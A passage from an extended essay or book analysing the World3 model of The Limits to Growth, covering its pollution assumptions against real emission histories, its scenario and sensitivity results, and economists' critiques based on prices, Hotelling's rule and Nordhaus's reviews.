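In the standard run, each ton of resources and each dollar of farm inputs keeps generating the same amount of pollution however bad conditions become, and nobody responds by installing filters or banning pesticides. Economists objected that World3's treatment of resources ignores how people respond to scarcity, and the same objection applies to pollution. The incentives differ, though, because a mine owner profits from finding more ore, while a factory owner gains nothing from cleaning up smoke that blows over other people's land.

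Nordhaus conceded in 1992 that economists could not guarantee that markets would solve environmental problems unaided. Governments could in principle make polluters pay, through taxes on emissions or permits sold at auction, but he thought legislators had "proved immune to these ideas". He described a newer view in which growth might be limited by wastes that overwhelm the planet, or by a lack of political will to control them, rather than by resources running out. Economists' views on pollution were therefore closer to those in *The Limits to Growth* than the dispute over minerals suggests.

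The 1972 book's run with cleaner production assumed an immediate worldwide improvement at no cost, the opposite extreme from the standard run. Yet Meadows and colleagues had printed figures showing that the cost of pollution control rises steeply. In one American city, planners expected to pay $50,000 to remove 5 per cent of sulphur dioxide and $26 million to remove 48 per cent.

The 1992 version added a middle course by letting society invest industrial capital in pollution control. Turner (2008), in *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality*, describes the change as an adaptive structure that pursues a goal, such as a desired level of pollution, and notes that the team had already explored it in the 1974 technical report. In the version Wolfram documents, the target is 1.2 times the 1970 level. While pollution is above the target, technology can improve each year, which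 raises the capital industry needs for each unit of output.

This option is off by default. OpenModelica's *Scenario 3*, which follows a run in which pollution ruins farmland, turns it on in 2002. Wolfram gives the setting as a cut of 4 per cent a year, which would halve emissions per unit of output in 17 years if society could apply each improvement at once. But the model adds 20 years for developing and spreading the technology, and the pollution takes another 20 years to appear. Pollution arriving in the environment per unit of output therefore does not halve until the 2060s. Meadows and colleagues had a reasonable point about delays, but some responses since 1972 have been much faster.

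### Pollutants that people controlled

Sulphur dioxide, which comes mainly from burning coal and smelting metal and causes acid rain, is the clearest case of falling emissions. World emissions peaked around 1980 and were roughly 40 per cent lower by the early 2020s, even though the world burned far more coal. The United States cut its emissions by more than 90 per cent, from about 31 million short tons in 1970 to under 2 million. For the city in the 1972 book, costs rose steeply well before a 50 per cent reduction. American power companies switched to low-sulphur coal and natural gas and fitted equipment to clean their exhaust gases. Part of the pressure to do so came from a market in emission permits that Congress created in 1990, though Nordhaus described legislators as immune to the idea in 1992. China's emissions peaked in the mid-2000s and then fell by more than two-thirds.

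This success is weak evidence about World3's pollution stock, because sulphur dioxide stays in the air for only days. It does show that societies will pay to reduce pollution when the victims live nearby and the benefits come quickly. Persistent pollutants are a harder test, but people have controlled several of them too.

Lead is one of the substances that Meadows and colleagues named. Countries began removing it from petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. The typical blood lead level of young American children fell by about 95 per cent between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s. In Greenland, where the book had reported a steep increase in lead, glaciologists found in 1991 that the lead in fresh snow had fallen to less than a seventh of its level in the late 1960s.

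World3's emission equation could produce this result only with a change in its constants, because the world uses far more lead now than in 1970. Most of it goes into batteries, which recyclers can collect, but lead pollution persists where they do so carelessly. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimated in 2020 that one child in three had harmful levels of lead in the blood.

DDT use followed a path close to the phase-out that Randers and Meadows had simulated to illustrate how slowly the damage would fade. Farmers and health agencies used about 100,000 tons a year around 1970. By the 2000s, world use had fallen to a few thousand tons a year, almost all of it for malaria control.

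Ozone-depleting gases fit World3's definition of persistent pollution best. Industry made them, they spread worldwide and last for decades, and they thin the ozone layer, which exposes people and crops to more ultraviolet light. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty covers. Industrial countries had ended nearly all their CFC production by 1996, within nine years of the protocol and in less than half the time it takes to develop a new technology in World3.

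The environment has recovered as slowly as Meadows and colleagues warned. CFC-12, the most abundant CFC, lasts about a century in the air, and its concentration is only about a tenth below its peak of two decades ago. The 2022 scientific assessment for the Montreal Protocol projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. In this case, World3 modeled the delay correctly but not how people responded.

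### Pollutants that kept growing

Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, by contrast, rose from about 15 billion tons in 1970 to a record of about 38 billion in 2025, according to the Global Carbon Project, a research network that compiles the yearly figures. The average concentration in the air rose from about 326 parts per million to about 426. Meadows and colleagues had hoped that nuclear power would stop the rise before it measurably affected the climate. Instead the world has warmed by more than one degree Celsius.

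Emissions grew at about 1.7 per cent a year over the period. In World3, resource use drives industrial pollution, and it was growing at more than 5 per cent a year in the early 1970s. So even the least controlled major pollutant has grown much more slowly than the model's early trend, though it has kept growing for more than half a century since scientists first raised the alarm.

Plastic production has grown at the pace of the model. Factories made about 35 million tons in 1970 and, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), about 460 million in 2019, an increase of more than 5 per cent a year. The OECD estimated that 22 million tons leaked into the environment in 2019 and that recyclers recovered only 9 per cent of plastic waste. Talks on a plastics treaty in Geneva in August 2025 ended without agreement. Plastics fit World3's definition of persistent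 pollution because they last for decades or longer and have reached the deep sea and human blood. However, researchers have not shown that plastic at present levels shortens lives or lowers harvests on a measurable scale.

A few industries produced the controlled pollutants, substitutes existed or soon appeared, and the change cost little relative to the size of the economy. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, comes from nearly every activity that uses energy, and plastics come from nearly every kind of packaging. World3's fixed emission factors describe the controlled pollutants poorly but fit carbon dioxide and plastics better.

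### Is carbon dioxide a fair stand-in?

To compare World3's pollution curve with real data, Turner looked for pollutants that come from industry or farming, spread worldwide, last for decades and damage ecosystems enough to eventually affect food and health. Ideally he would have added them up, weighting each by its persistence and effect. He could not find long enough global series for most of them, so he used carbon dioxide alone.

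There are good arguments for this choice. Carbon dioxide meets all four criteria. It comes mainly from fossil fuels, which belong to World3's resource stock, so the link between resource use and pollution is real. Its main threat is to farming, as in the model. Falling levels of lead or DDT don't offset its effects, so a single uncontrolled pollutant could cause the kind of crisis World3 describes.

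But an index that contains only carbon dioxide leaves out the pollutants that people managed to control. If Turner had been able to build his weighted sum, the decline in lead, DDT and ozone-depleting gases would have lowered it. Carbon dioxide is the one pollutant with good data, and people have largely failed to control it, so the comparison tests World3 where it is most likely to do well.

The result also depends on the starting point. Turner subtracted 300 parts per million, roughly the 1900 level, from the carbon dioxide concentration because he took World3 to begin with no pollution. On this basis, the excess in 2000 was 2.7 times its 1970 level, against a little over three times in the standard run, a difference of about 15 per cent. If the pre-industrial level of 280 is subtracted instead, the excess had only doubled by 2000, and the standard run is more than 50 per cent too high.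 Neither baseline matches the model exactly, because by Wolfram's figures World3 starts in 1900 with 25 million units of pollution, 18 per cent of the 1970 stock.

World3's damage tables do not describe carbon dioxide well. Turner gives 560 parts per million as a possible level for 2050 if emissions grow fast, which is a pollution index of about 10 on his scale. At that index, land in World3 loses 10 per cent of its fertility every year and, in the worked example, settles 41 per cent below its original fertility. Losses in crop studies are smaller, at roughly 3 to 7 per cent of main crop yields per degree of warming before farmers adapt. Two or three degrees of warming would still reduce harvests, but by less than the model's table implies.

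Carbon dioxide also differs from World3's pollutants in timing. It enters the air at once instead of after a twenty-year delay, though the warming that follows takes time. The oceans and plants absorb about half of each year's emissions, but much of the rest stays in the air for centuries. World3's pollutants have a half-life of a few years at moderate levels, so if all emissions stopped, the model's pollution index would fall back below its 1970 level within a few decades.

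## The published scenarios and how sensitive they are

To test their warning, Meadows and colleagues added one remedy after another to World3 and checked whether growth could continue to 2100. The 1972 book prints twelve runs. In seven, nobody deliberately restrains growth, and all seven end in collapse. In the other five, society limits population, capital or both, and two of those runs remain stable until 2100.

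### Seven runs without deliberate limits

Only the standard run has definite dates, which come from the 1974 technical report. For the others, the book describes the order of events but leaves the years vague. The doubled resource stock is in place from 1900, and all the other changes begin in 1975.

| Run | What changes | Limit reached | How growth ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Nothing | Resources | Output per person peaks about 2015, population about 2030 |
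| Doubled resources | Twice the original stock | Pollution | Industry peaks higher, then food falls and deaths jump |
| "Unlimited" resources | Doubled stock, and a quarter of the resource use per unit of output | Pollution | Population peaks at about the same level, then falls faster and further |
| Pollution control | As above, and a quarter of the pollution per unit of output | Farmland | Food per person falls, then industrial output, then population |
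| Higher yields | As above, and doubled yields | Pollution | Output per person nears the American level of 1970, but only briefly |
| Birth control | Pollution control run, with perfect birth control instead of higher yields | Farmland | Food crisis comes about 20 years later than with pollution control alone |
| Higher yields and birth control | All the changes together | Farmland, resources and pollution | Population holds steady for a time, but growth still ends before 2100 |

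Meadows and colleagues included the run with "unlimited" resources as a concession to people who expected nuclear power to make it cheap to use poor ores and to recycle. They left pollution per unit of output unchanged in this run, although they noted that recycling would reduce solid waste and some toxic metals. In the model, birth control does not stop population growth because it only prevents unwanted births, and parents still want more than two children.

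### Why each remedy exposes another limit

The limits in World3 lie only a few doublings of output apart, so doubling the resource stock gives industry just enough time to reach the pollution limit. If resource use grows at 4 per cent a year from 1970, extraction from the original stock takes so much capital that industry stops growing around 2019. Doubling the stock moves that date to about 2035. By then, according to the pollution equations, industry alone would have raised the pollution index to about 10, the level at which land loses a tenth of its fertility every year. The index would reach about 19 in 2045 and 47 in 2055. Farming also pollutes, which brings the crisis forward.

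Each remedy is also a one-time change. In the run with higher yields, plentiful food and services let industrial output quadruple, which cancels the entire cut in pollution.

If output keeps growing by a fixed percentage, any single improvement only postpones the year when output reaches a fixed limit. That can be worked out without a computer, but World3 is needed to produce the steep fall that follows, which comes from the delays and from damage that causes more damage.

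Meadows and colleagues called their resource assumptions "more optimistic than realistic", and thought cost would probably prevent pollution from being cut by more than three-quarters. Hecox reports that critics questioned this limit. Some later evidence supports the critics, since the United States has cut sulphur dioxide, and the world has cut ozone-depleting gases, by much more than that. But carbon dioxide emissions per unit of world output have only roughly halved since 1970, so the book's assumption of an immediate fall to a quarter was generous for the pollutant that matters most.

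### Stopping growth deliberately

The five remaining runs restrain growth itself. Meadows and colleagues began by making births equal deaths from 1975 while leaving capital free to grow. Industrial output per person rose even faster because the population sharing it no longer grew, and industry collapsed when resources ran down. They described the birth rule as an experimental device. During the collapse, it absurdly made births rise to match deaths. They then also held capital constant from 1985 by making investment equal depreciation. This prevented the steep collapse, but output slowly declined as extraction took more of the fixed capital stock.

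It took seven policies together to produce a lasting equilibrium:

- Births equal deaths from 1975, and industrial investment equals depreciation from 1990.
- Industry uses a quarter as many resources per unit of output.
- People choose more services, such as education and health care, and fewer factory goods.
- Industry and farming generate a quarter as much pollution per unit of output.
- Society invests in food production even where this does not pay, so that everyone has enough to eat.
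- Farmers put enriching and preserving the soil first, for example by composting city waste.
- Industry designs its buildings and machines to last longer.

The last six begin in 1975. In this run, population settles slightly above its level in the early 1970s and life expectancy is nearly 70 years. Food per person is more than twice the 1970 average. Average income is about $1,800, three times the world average at the time and half the American average.

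A second version drops the rigid rule on births and deaths. Everyone has perfect birth control, and couples want two children on average. Industry holds output per person at about its 1975 level and turns any surplus capacity to consumer goods. According to *Major Global Modeling Studies*, population levels off at about 6 billion in 2050. At that level of output the world would use about 2 billion units of resources a year, so extraction costs would stay flat until well into the twenty-second century. The equilibrium stays stable to the end of the World3 run, but Meadows and colleagues acknowledged that it would not last forever. They suggested that 70 years, one human lifetime, was a reasonable period to plan for.

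When the same policies start in 2000 instead of 1975, food and resource shortages appear before 2100. During the 25-year delay, the simulated world uses about as many resources as it uses between 1975 and 2100 when the policies start in 1975.

Taken literally, this run implies that the chance of a lasting equilibrium passed around 2000. Yet the 2004 book has a sustainable run in which society acts in 2002. One reason for the change is that every scenario after the first in that book assumes more abundant or more accessible resources, as listed in Wolfram's *World3*. The date at which it becomes too late to act therefore depends heavily on the assumed resource stock, which is one of the least certain numbers in the model.

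*The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that the design of the scenarios makes avoiding collapse depend on stabilising population, capital and pollution together. This fairly describes the runs in the 1972 book, which test one-time improvements in technology with growth unrestrained, then restraints on growth with and without such improvements. No run combines continuing growth with continuing improvements in technology.

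### Does collapse depend on the exact numbers?

Meadows and colleagues changed assumptions and reran the model to support their claim that the pattern of growth and collapse would still occur despite large errors in the data. In *Parameter sensitivity of the limits to growth world model*, Vermeulen and de Jongh (1976) did this more systematically, altering each constant by a small percentage and recording how much the main variables changed. The most sensitive constants included the capital-output ratio, the lifetime of industrial capital and the share of industrial output that people consume.

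Vermeulen and de Jongh then changed those three constants together, by 10 per cent each from 1975. They raised the capital-output ratio and the consumption share and cut the lifetime of capital. World population no longer collapsed.

Such small changes matter because capital grows by new investment minus depreciation. These two numbers are similar in size, so modest changes in each can greatly alter the difference.

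| Constants from 1975 | Reinvested share | Capital-output ratio | Lifetime | Growth of industrial capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 3.0 | 14 years | 3.9% a year |
| Changed by 10% to slow growth | 31% | 3.3 | 12.6 years | 0.9% a year |
| Changed by 10% to speed growth | 39% | 2.7 | 15.4 years | 7.3% a year |

Industry grows at 0.9 per cent a year and population at 2.1 per cent, so output per person falls. World3 avoids collapse in this case because industrial growth nearly stops, which is close to what Meadows and colleagues recommended. The experiment therefore does not refute their claim that continued growth leads to collapse, but it shows that errors of 10 per cent in three constants can determine whether the model has much growth. Simon Kuznets's estimates of the capital-output ratio alone varied by far more than 10 per cent.

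*Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) interprets the study as showing that the modellers had to tune sensitive constants to get their published results. Sensitivity alone does not show this, but the modellers did choose the 14-year lifetime of capital this way, so the criticism is fair for at least one of the three constants.

Changing a few constants by hand cannot show how often such combinations would arise by chance, so Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019) repeated the standard run a million times in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*. Each time, they drew every constant and table at random from a range around its original value. The range was narrow where Meadows's team had several sources of data, and wide, typically 15 to 20 per cent, where the team had relied on intuition or a single source. Heath and colleagues acknowledged that some ranges were essentially arbitrary.

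The numbers varied greatly from run to run. Population in 2030 spanned a range of 3.76 billion across the middle 90 per cent of runs, although the standard run peaks at only about 7 billion. Industrial output per person in 2000 had a standard deviation of about $110, compared with a standard-run value of $300. Pollution was the least certain variable. But more than 95 per cent of the runs had nearly the same shape, with growth followed by decline. Of 100 runs that Heath and colleagues plotted individually, two kept growing slowly until 2100.

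These findings are compatible with those of Vermeulen and de Jongh. Heath and colleagues drew each constant independently. If 10 per cent is about one standard deviation, only about four random draws in a thousand would avert collapse by moving all three capital constants at least that far in the direction of slow growth. Real errors may not be independent, though. If the modellers overestimated investment in general, for instance, several constants would be wrong in the same direction.

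Later work also suggests that the shape is more robust than the early critics thought. In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues refitted the constants of a later version of the model to recent data and still obtained overshoot and collapse. In *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model* (2021), Jochaud Du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti ranked the influence of the model's constants and feedback loops. They judged that some early analyses, Vermeulen and de Jongh's in particular, had reached incorrect conclusions because they treated the inputs too generically.

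### Does it depend on the form of the equations?

Heath and colleagues used the same equations in all million runs. When they varied a table, they shifted the whole curve up or down but kept its general form, so the cost of extraction, for example, always stays flat at first and then climbs steeply. The resource stock never has an inflow, and they noted that leaving out renewable resources nearly guarantees a collapse. They thought errors of this kind could be larger than those from uncertain constants. Their result shows that collapse is a stable property of World3, which is a weaker claim than saying the world is likely to collapse.

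Changing the model's structure can remove the collapse without any change in policy. Making the capital-output ratio rise with the capital stock could do this. *Major Global Modeling Studies* points to another structural assumption, that technology cannot substitute for resources. It also quotes a critic who found the conclusions unsurprising because the modellers had assumed that limits exist and that the world would reach them, which left only the date and manner of the crisis to be computed.

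Sam Cole and Ray Curnow of the Sussex group tested the equations by running the model backwards from 1900. They reasoned that if it reproduced the years after 1900, it should also give sensible results for the years before. Instead, population rose to impossible levels going back in time, as if the people of 1900 were the survivors of a nineteenth-century catastrophe.

Meadows's team replied that a model with irreversible flows cannot run backwards. In the model, natural processes remove half of the pollution stock every year and a half. An error in the starting amount therefore soon fades when the model runs forwards, but doubles every year and a half when it runs backwards. If the half-life stayed the same, an initial error of 1 per cent would grow after 20 years to more than a hundred times the original stock. The backward run therefore measures how fast small errors grow and is weak evidence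 of how well the model describes history.

The modellers were right about this. A fairer test would be to start World3 in 1850 with that year's figures and run it forwards, to check whether constants chosen to fit the twentieth century also fit the nineteenth.

### Does it depend on leaving out continuing progress?

Robert Boyd reported the earliest experiment with continuing progress in "World Dynamics: A Note" (*Science*, August 1972). He used World2, the only version whose equations were then public. He added a sixth main variable, technology, which grew over time and let people produce more food, use fewer resources and cause less pollution. He also made births fall further as people became richer. Population then levelled off at a high standard of living, without a collapse.

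Boyd offered this to show that World2's results match the optimism or pessimism of its user, not as a better forecast. The model therefore cannot settle the disagreement between optimists and pessimists. Hecox cites the paper as a discussion of the "ideological poles" of the debate.

Oerlemans, Tellings and De Vries made a related change to World2 in the same month. In their version, society responds to worsening conditions, which could also prevent the collapse. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, examined two important modifications of the world model and concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated its value for policy.

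In *Models of Doom*, Cole and Curnow replaced the single-step changes of the 1972 book with small yearly improvements. They let available resources grow by one or two per cent a year through discovery and recycling, and let pollution control and farm yields improve at similar rates. With progress in all these areas at once, the collapse moved beyond the end of the run. With progress in only one area, another limit stopped growth.

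A calculation for resources shows why such modest rates have so much effect. If use grows at 4 per cent a year from 1970, the stock lasts until 2029 without new discoveries. If discoveries enlarge the remaining stock by 2 per cent a year, it lasts until about 2057. If industry also uses 2 per cent less of the resource per unit of output each year, it lasts until after 2200.

Meadows's team answered that such progress requires society to divert capital to developing and installing cleaner processes, which takes decades. Under the growth formula, if new technology requires a fifth more capital per unit of output, the capital-output ratio rises from 3 to 3.6, and capital growth falls from 3.9 to 2.1 per cent a year. The slower growth also reduces pressure on resources and the environment.

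The modellers also objected that a percentage improvement repeated every year is a far stronger assumption than a single large one. Over the 130 years from 1970 to 2100, growth of 2 per cent a year multiplies the resource stock by 13, and a yearly saving of 2 per cent cuts use per unit of output to a fourteenth. Together they let resources support about 180 times as much output. The single steps in the 1972 book, a doubled stock and a cut in use per unit to a quarter, allow eight times as much. In the modellers' view, critics who assumed endless exponential improvement had assumed from the start that there were no limits.

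That objection applies to both sides. World3's economy also grows exponentially until something stops it, so allowing technology only one step determines much of the outcome in advance. The historical record shows only how long steady progress has lasted so far. Estimates of the world's copper, including what miners have already extracted, have grown by about 2.3 per cent a year since 1970, slightly faster than Cole and Curnow assumed. But most of that total is in deposits that geologists expect to exist and have yet to find, and the estimates may not keep growing at that rate for another 75 years.

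In *Technology Benchmarks for Sustained Economic Growth*, the economist Kenneth Simons asked how fast technology would have to improve to sustain growth. In his small model, output depends on capital and on the quality of the environment. Growing capital damages the environment, and better technology reduces the damage. He proved that there is always some path of improvement that prevents a collapse. However, an economy whose technology stays above the minimum path at every date can still collapse. Better technology early on lets the economy grow faster, so it can reach a dangerous level of damage sooner, before technology is good enough to prevent a collapse. A society that improves its technology only at the last moment may also eventually need a higher level of it. Simons then used World3 to estimate how fast several technologies would need to improve.

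The modellers eventually added continuing technological progress themselves, in resource use as well as pollution control, and assumed that it requires capital and takes effect after a long delay. One scenario in the 2004 book assumes a larger stock of resources and combines pollution control, higher yields, farmland protection and more efficient resource use. In this run, the world supports a large and fairly prosperous population for most of the century, but living standards then decline as the costs of the technologies build up.

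This ending is much milder than the collapses in the 1972 runs, and Meadows and colleagues obtained it without restraining population or investment. The late decline still depends on how much they assumed each further improvement would cost. For pollution, they could cite examples of steeply rising costs, such as a sugar plant that would pay a hundred times as much to remove all its organic waste as to remove 30 per cent. But such examples reflect the equipment available at one time, and better processes can lower the cost of every level of removal. Nobody had measured how costs would change over a century of research, so the 2004 run cannot show that the decline is unavoidable.

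## The economists' objections about prices, substitution and technical progress

Whether growth in World3 ends in collapse depends largely on how fast people learn to do without whatever is running short. In economists' theory, people learn this because scarcity raises prices and higher prices change their behaviour. World3 has no prices, and many economists who reviewed *The Limits to Growth* thought this was the model's main fault.

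### The reception of the book

Kneese and Ridker of Resources for the Future reviewed *The Limits to Growth* in the *Washington Post* on the day of its launch. They criticised the model's ill-defined relationships and objected that, although the uncertainty grew the further the simulation ran, "the computer keeps right on charting precise lines for nearly 150 years". Their colleague Gordon remembered the review as polite but very critical.

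A month later in the *New York Times*, Passell, Roberts and Ross called the book "an empty and misleading work". They complained that in its model, demands on the planet grew exponentially while technology made only a few fixed improvements. They pointed out that with the telephone equipment of 1900, the telephone company would have needed 20 million operators by 1972. They also feared that people who believed only an end to growth could stop pollution might not bother to clean up smokestacks. Of their own forecasts, the cleaner cars they thought within reach arrived within a few years, but nuclear fusion, which they expected people to harness within fifty years, has yet to supply a power grid.

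Carl Kaysen, an economist who directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, reviewed the book for *Foreign Affairs* under the title "The Computer That Printed Out W\*O\*L\*F\*". He told the Dutch journalist Willem Oltmans that the model ignored adjustment through prices, one of the most elementary ideas in economics.

Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, where Forrester also worked, remarked in a *New York Times* news story reprinted by Creative Computing (1976) that if manufacturers still built cars as they had thirty years earlier, they would already have run out of steel. In *Is the End of the World at Hand?* (1973), he called Forrester "either the Christopher Columbus or the Dr. Strangelove of this business". According to the blogger eoinaldo, in *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom* (2026), Solow's main argument was that the model's results followed from its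 assumptions, so different assumptions would produce different results.

In Britain, Wilfred Beckerman attacked *The Limits to Growth* in his inaugural lecture at University College London, calling it a "brazen, impudent piece of nonsense". He estimated that the top mile of the earth's crust held about a million times as much metal as known reserves, enough for 100 million years. This estimate has the same weakness as the book's mineral table, since it leaves out the cost of extraction.

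The book had many admirers outside economics. The columnist Anthony Lewis thought it "likely to be one of the most important documents of our age". Sicco Mansholt, who became president of the European Commission in March 1972, had seen an early version and urged his colleagues to put quality of life before growth. *Towards The Limits to Growth?* (Seefried, 2011) describes particularly intense debates in West Germany and Britain, where a critique of growth had been spreading since the late 1960s. When oil prices quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, many readers thought events had confirmed the book, and Dennis Meadows cited the energy crisis in its defence. An essay in *The New York Review of Books* replied that the food and oil shortages had almost nothing to do with the difficulties the book had described. Oil had become expensive because Arab producers cut supply and the exporting countries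 raised prices, not because it had run out.

By 1976, according to Gordon, the publisher counted 2.4 million copies of *The Limits to Growth* in print, and American presidential candidates were repeating its themes. *Limits to growth: Human economy and planetary boundaries* credits the book with prompting President Jimmy Carter and the Canadian prime minister Pierre Trudeau to launch similar studies. No government adopted a policy of ending growth, however, and the Club of Rome itself moved away from the idea. Gordon concluded from press reports of its 1976 meeting in Philadelphia that the Club no longer believed in insurmountable physical limits and cared more about the gap between rich and poor countries.

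### How a price responds to scarcity

If copper becomes harder to obtain, buyers compete for what there is and the price rises. Manufacturers then use thinner wire or switch to aluminium, scrap dealers collect more old pipes, and mining companies explore more and open mines that were unprofitable at the old price. Engineers also have more reason to look for substitutes. These responses reduce demand or increase supply, which limits the rise in price. In system dynamics terms, the price is part of a balancing loop.

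The strength of the loop depends on how much people react to price. If use falls by about half a per cent for every 1 per cent rise in price, a doubling of the price cuts use by 29 per cent. If output then grows at 4 per cent a year and the resource price at 3 per cent, resource use grows at 2.5 per cent instead of 4. World3's supply, which would last 250 years at constant use, then lasts 79 years instead of 60. Saving delays exhaustion but doesn't prevent it. To escape the limit, people have to find more of the resource or replace it with something outside the model's fixed stock.

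Meadows's team thought the model could leave out prices and link scarcity directly to people's response, but the standard run leaves out most of the response too. In an interview for Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974), William Nordhaus complained that people in Forrester's World2 run out of resources without economising or recycling, like lemmings going over a cliff.

### Hotelling's rule

Price responses would come too late if prices rose only once the mines were nearly empty. Harold Hotelling explained in 1931 why the price should start to rise much earlier. Solow took up the theory in a lecture to the American Economic Association in December 1973, published as *The Economics of Resources or the Resources of Economics* (1974). He admitted that, like everyone else, he had been "suckered" into reading *The Limits to Growth*. He opened with a passage about people using up the world's minerals and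 forests too cheaply and too fast, then revealed that its author was Hotelling, not an environmentalist.

Hotelling asked when the owner of a mine would choose to sell. Call the price minus the cost of extraction the rent. The owner can sell a ton today and earn interest on the rent, or keep the ton in the ground and hope that its rent grows. If owners expect the rent to grow more slowly than the interest rate, they sell now. This lowers today's price and leaves less to sell later, which raises the future price. Selling stops being more attractive than waiting only when

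rent in year t = rent today × (1 + interest rate)^t.

For example, suppose a barrel of oil sells for $50 and costs $40 to produce, with interest at 5 per cent. The rent is $10 today and grows with interest to $16 after ten years and $43 after thirty. If the production cost stays the same, the price rises to $56 and then $83. If a substitute cost $100 a barrel, oil would reach that price after about 37 years, just as the owners sold the last of it. The price rises by only 1 per cent in the first year, so buyers have decades to adjust.

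Owners who foresaw the steep rise in extraction costs in World3 would hold back some of their ore to sell later at a higher price. Prices would then rise earlier, and people would start using less ore before the squeeze on capital began. This happens only if the owners see the scarcity coming, and even then they may sell too fast if they fear a government will seize their mines.

Technical progress can hide growing scarcity for a while. If the production cost in the example falls by 2 per cent a year, the price falls to about $49 after seven years, then climbs to $65 after thirty. Robert Pindyck showed in 1978 that exploration can have a similar effect, with prices falling while new deposits are easy to find and rising once they become hard to find. A falling price is therefore weak evidence that a resource will stay abundant. Gaudet (2007) reviewed 75 years of work on Hotelling's rule and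 gave extraction costs, market structure and uncertainty as reasons why actual prices can depart from it.

### What nobody owns

Hotelling's argument applies only where an owner can profit from waiting. No one owns clean air, so its price stays at zero however scarce it becomes. Nordhaus told Oltmans that people could not expect the price system to solve this problem, though he was less worried about coal, ores and oil. He later gave the example of the Rhine, where towns and factories upstream do not pay for the waste they discharge and swimmers in the Netherlands do not pay for clean water. There is therefore no market in which the value of discharging waste can be compared with the value of clean water.

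Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who commented on Nordhaus's 1992 paper, found it ironic that many renewable resources are in much greater danger than minerals, which textbooks call exhaustible. Minerals have owners and prices, and companies keep finding more of them, while fish, forests and wild animals are often open to anyone. Some species also need a minimum population, because scattered survivors cannot find mates fast enough to replace those that die. Below that number, the population shrinks even if hunting stops. Hunters did not shoot every passenger pigeon, but the species died out. Stavins thought overshoot and collapse could really happen in such cases.

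Governments can also distort prices that would otherwise work. Russian oil sold for 10 to 20 per cent of the world price in the summer of 1992, which encouraged waste. The price argument is therefore strongest for metals in open markets and weakest for carbon dioxide, which most countries still let people emit for free or tax lightly.

### Nordhaus against World2

The best-known academic attack, Nordhaus's *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (*Economic Journal*, 1973), was directed at Forrester's World2. Nordhaus complained that "not a single relationship or variable" came from actual data or empirical studies, in a passage that the economist Steve Keen quotes on MacroBusiness (2020). Nordhaus told Oltmans that until somebody tested the equations, they might as well describe an ant colony.

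Nordhaus had three main objections to the content of World2. The model has no technical progress, although studies of the past hundred years had found output per unit of input growing by 1.5 to 3 per cent a year. Its resource users do not react to scarcity. Its population grows faster as people become richer, whereas almost every study had found the opposite. Nordhaus tested this last point with a simplified version of the model, in which people became richer than ever before when population growth fell to zero or slightly below.

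Nordhaus also claimed that doubling both the blast furnaces and the ore fields in World2 would quadruple the output of pig iron. Forrester multiplied output by a factor that falls from 1 to 0.5 as people use up the first half of the resource stock. Output does quadruple if capital doubles and the remaining stock doubles from half the original stock to all of it. But the factor depends on the share of the stock that is left, so a world that started with twice as many ore fields would have the same factor, and doubling its capital would only double its output.

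### The dispute over the birth-rate equation

Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied to Nordhaus in *The Debate on World Dynamics*, published in *Policy Sciences*. Their most specific charge concerned his graph comparing World2's population growth at different incomes with figures for real countries. He had drawn the model's line from its response to material living standards alone, holding food, crowding and pollution constant, although these change with income both in real countries and in the full model. When Forrester and colleagues ran the whole model, birth rates fell as income rose, broadly as in the historical data.

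Forrester's tables suggest that both sides had a point. With food, crowding and pollution at their normal levels, World2 gives these rates:

| Material living standard (1970 = 1) | Births per 1,000 people | Deaths per 1,000 people | Population growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44 | 50 | −0.6% a year |
| 1 | 40 | 28 | 1.2% a year |
| 2 | 34 | 20 | 1.4% a year |
| 5 | 28 | 14 | 1.4% a year |

In World2, births fall as people get richer, but deaths fall at least as fast, so population growth never drops back to its 1970 rate. Doubling food per person also raises births by 60 per cent. Nordhaus was therefore right that affluence alone does not slow population growth in the model. Births can fall in the full run because crowding increases along with income and discourages them. But crowding does not explain why Sweden had a much lower birth rate than India, which was far more densely populated.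 Forrester and colleagues showed that the graph was an unfair test, but they did not show that World2 had the right cause of falling births.

The objection applies much less to World3. Nordhaus told Oltmans that he thought World3 shared the fault, but in that model people want fewer children as industrial output per person grows.

Ugo Bardi's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018) defends Forrester by comparing World2 to Newton's law of gravitation. Newton also proposed his law without fitting a curve to data, then checked that it reproduced the orbits of the planets. The comparison supports Nordhaus's side more than Forrester's, because astronomers had measured the orbits of many planets precisely, whereas Sam Cole of the Sussex group found that the only real data Forrester seemed to have used were the world population figures for 1900 and 1970.

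Bardi has a stronger point about Nordhaus's complaint that Forrester lacked humility in running a model to 2100, because Nordhaus later built a climate model, DICE, that also runs a century or more ahead. Bardi suspects that the *Economic Journal* refused to print Forrester's reply, though he admits there is no record that Forrester asked it to.

### Nordhaus returns in 1992

Nordhaus attacked the model again when *Beyond the Limits* appeared. He now acknowledged that the modellers had tried to match some equations, such as those for population, to the evidence, and no longer wrote that they had no data. But he made another mistake in reading the model. One sustainable scenario aimed at an industrial output of $350 per person a year. Nordhaus took this for total income and concluded that Meadows and colleagues wanted to limit everyone to the living standards of Somalia or Chad.

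Industrial output in World3 is only part of income. A separate table in the model converts one into the other, and $350 of industrial output per person corresponds to an income of about $1,050 at 1968 prices, or roughly $3,700 at 1990 prices. This is a little below the average world income of $4,200 that Nordhaus gave for 1990. Meadows and colleagues had also overstated their case by claiming that a world at this level could match the material comforts of Europe.

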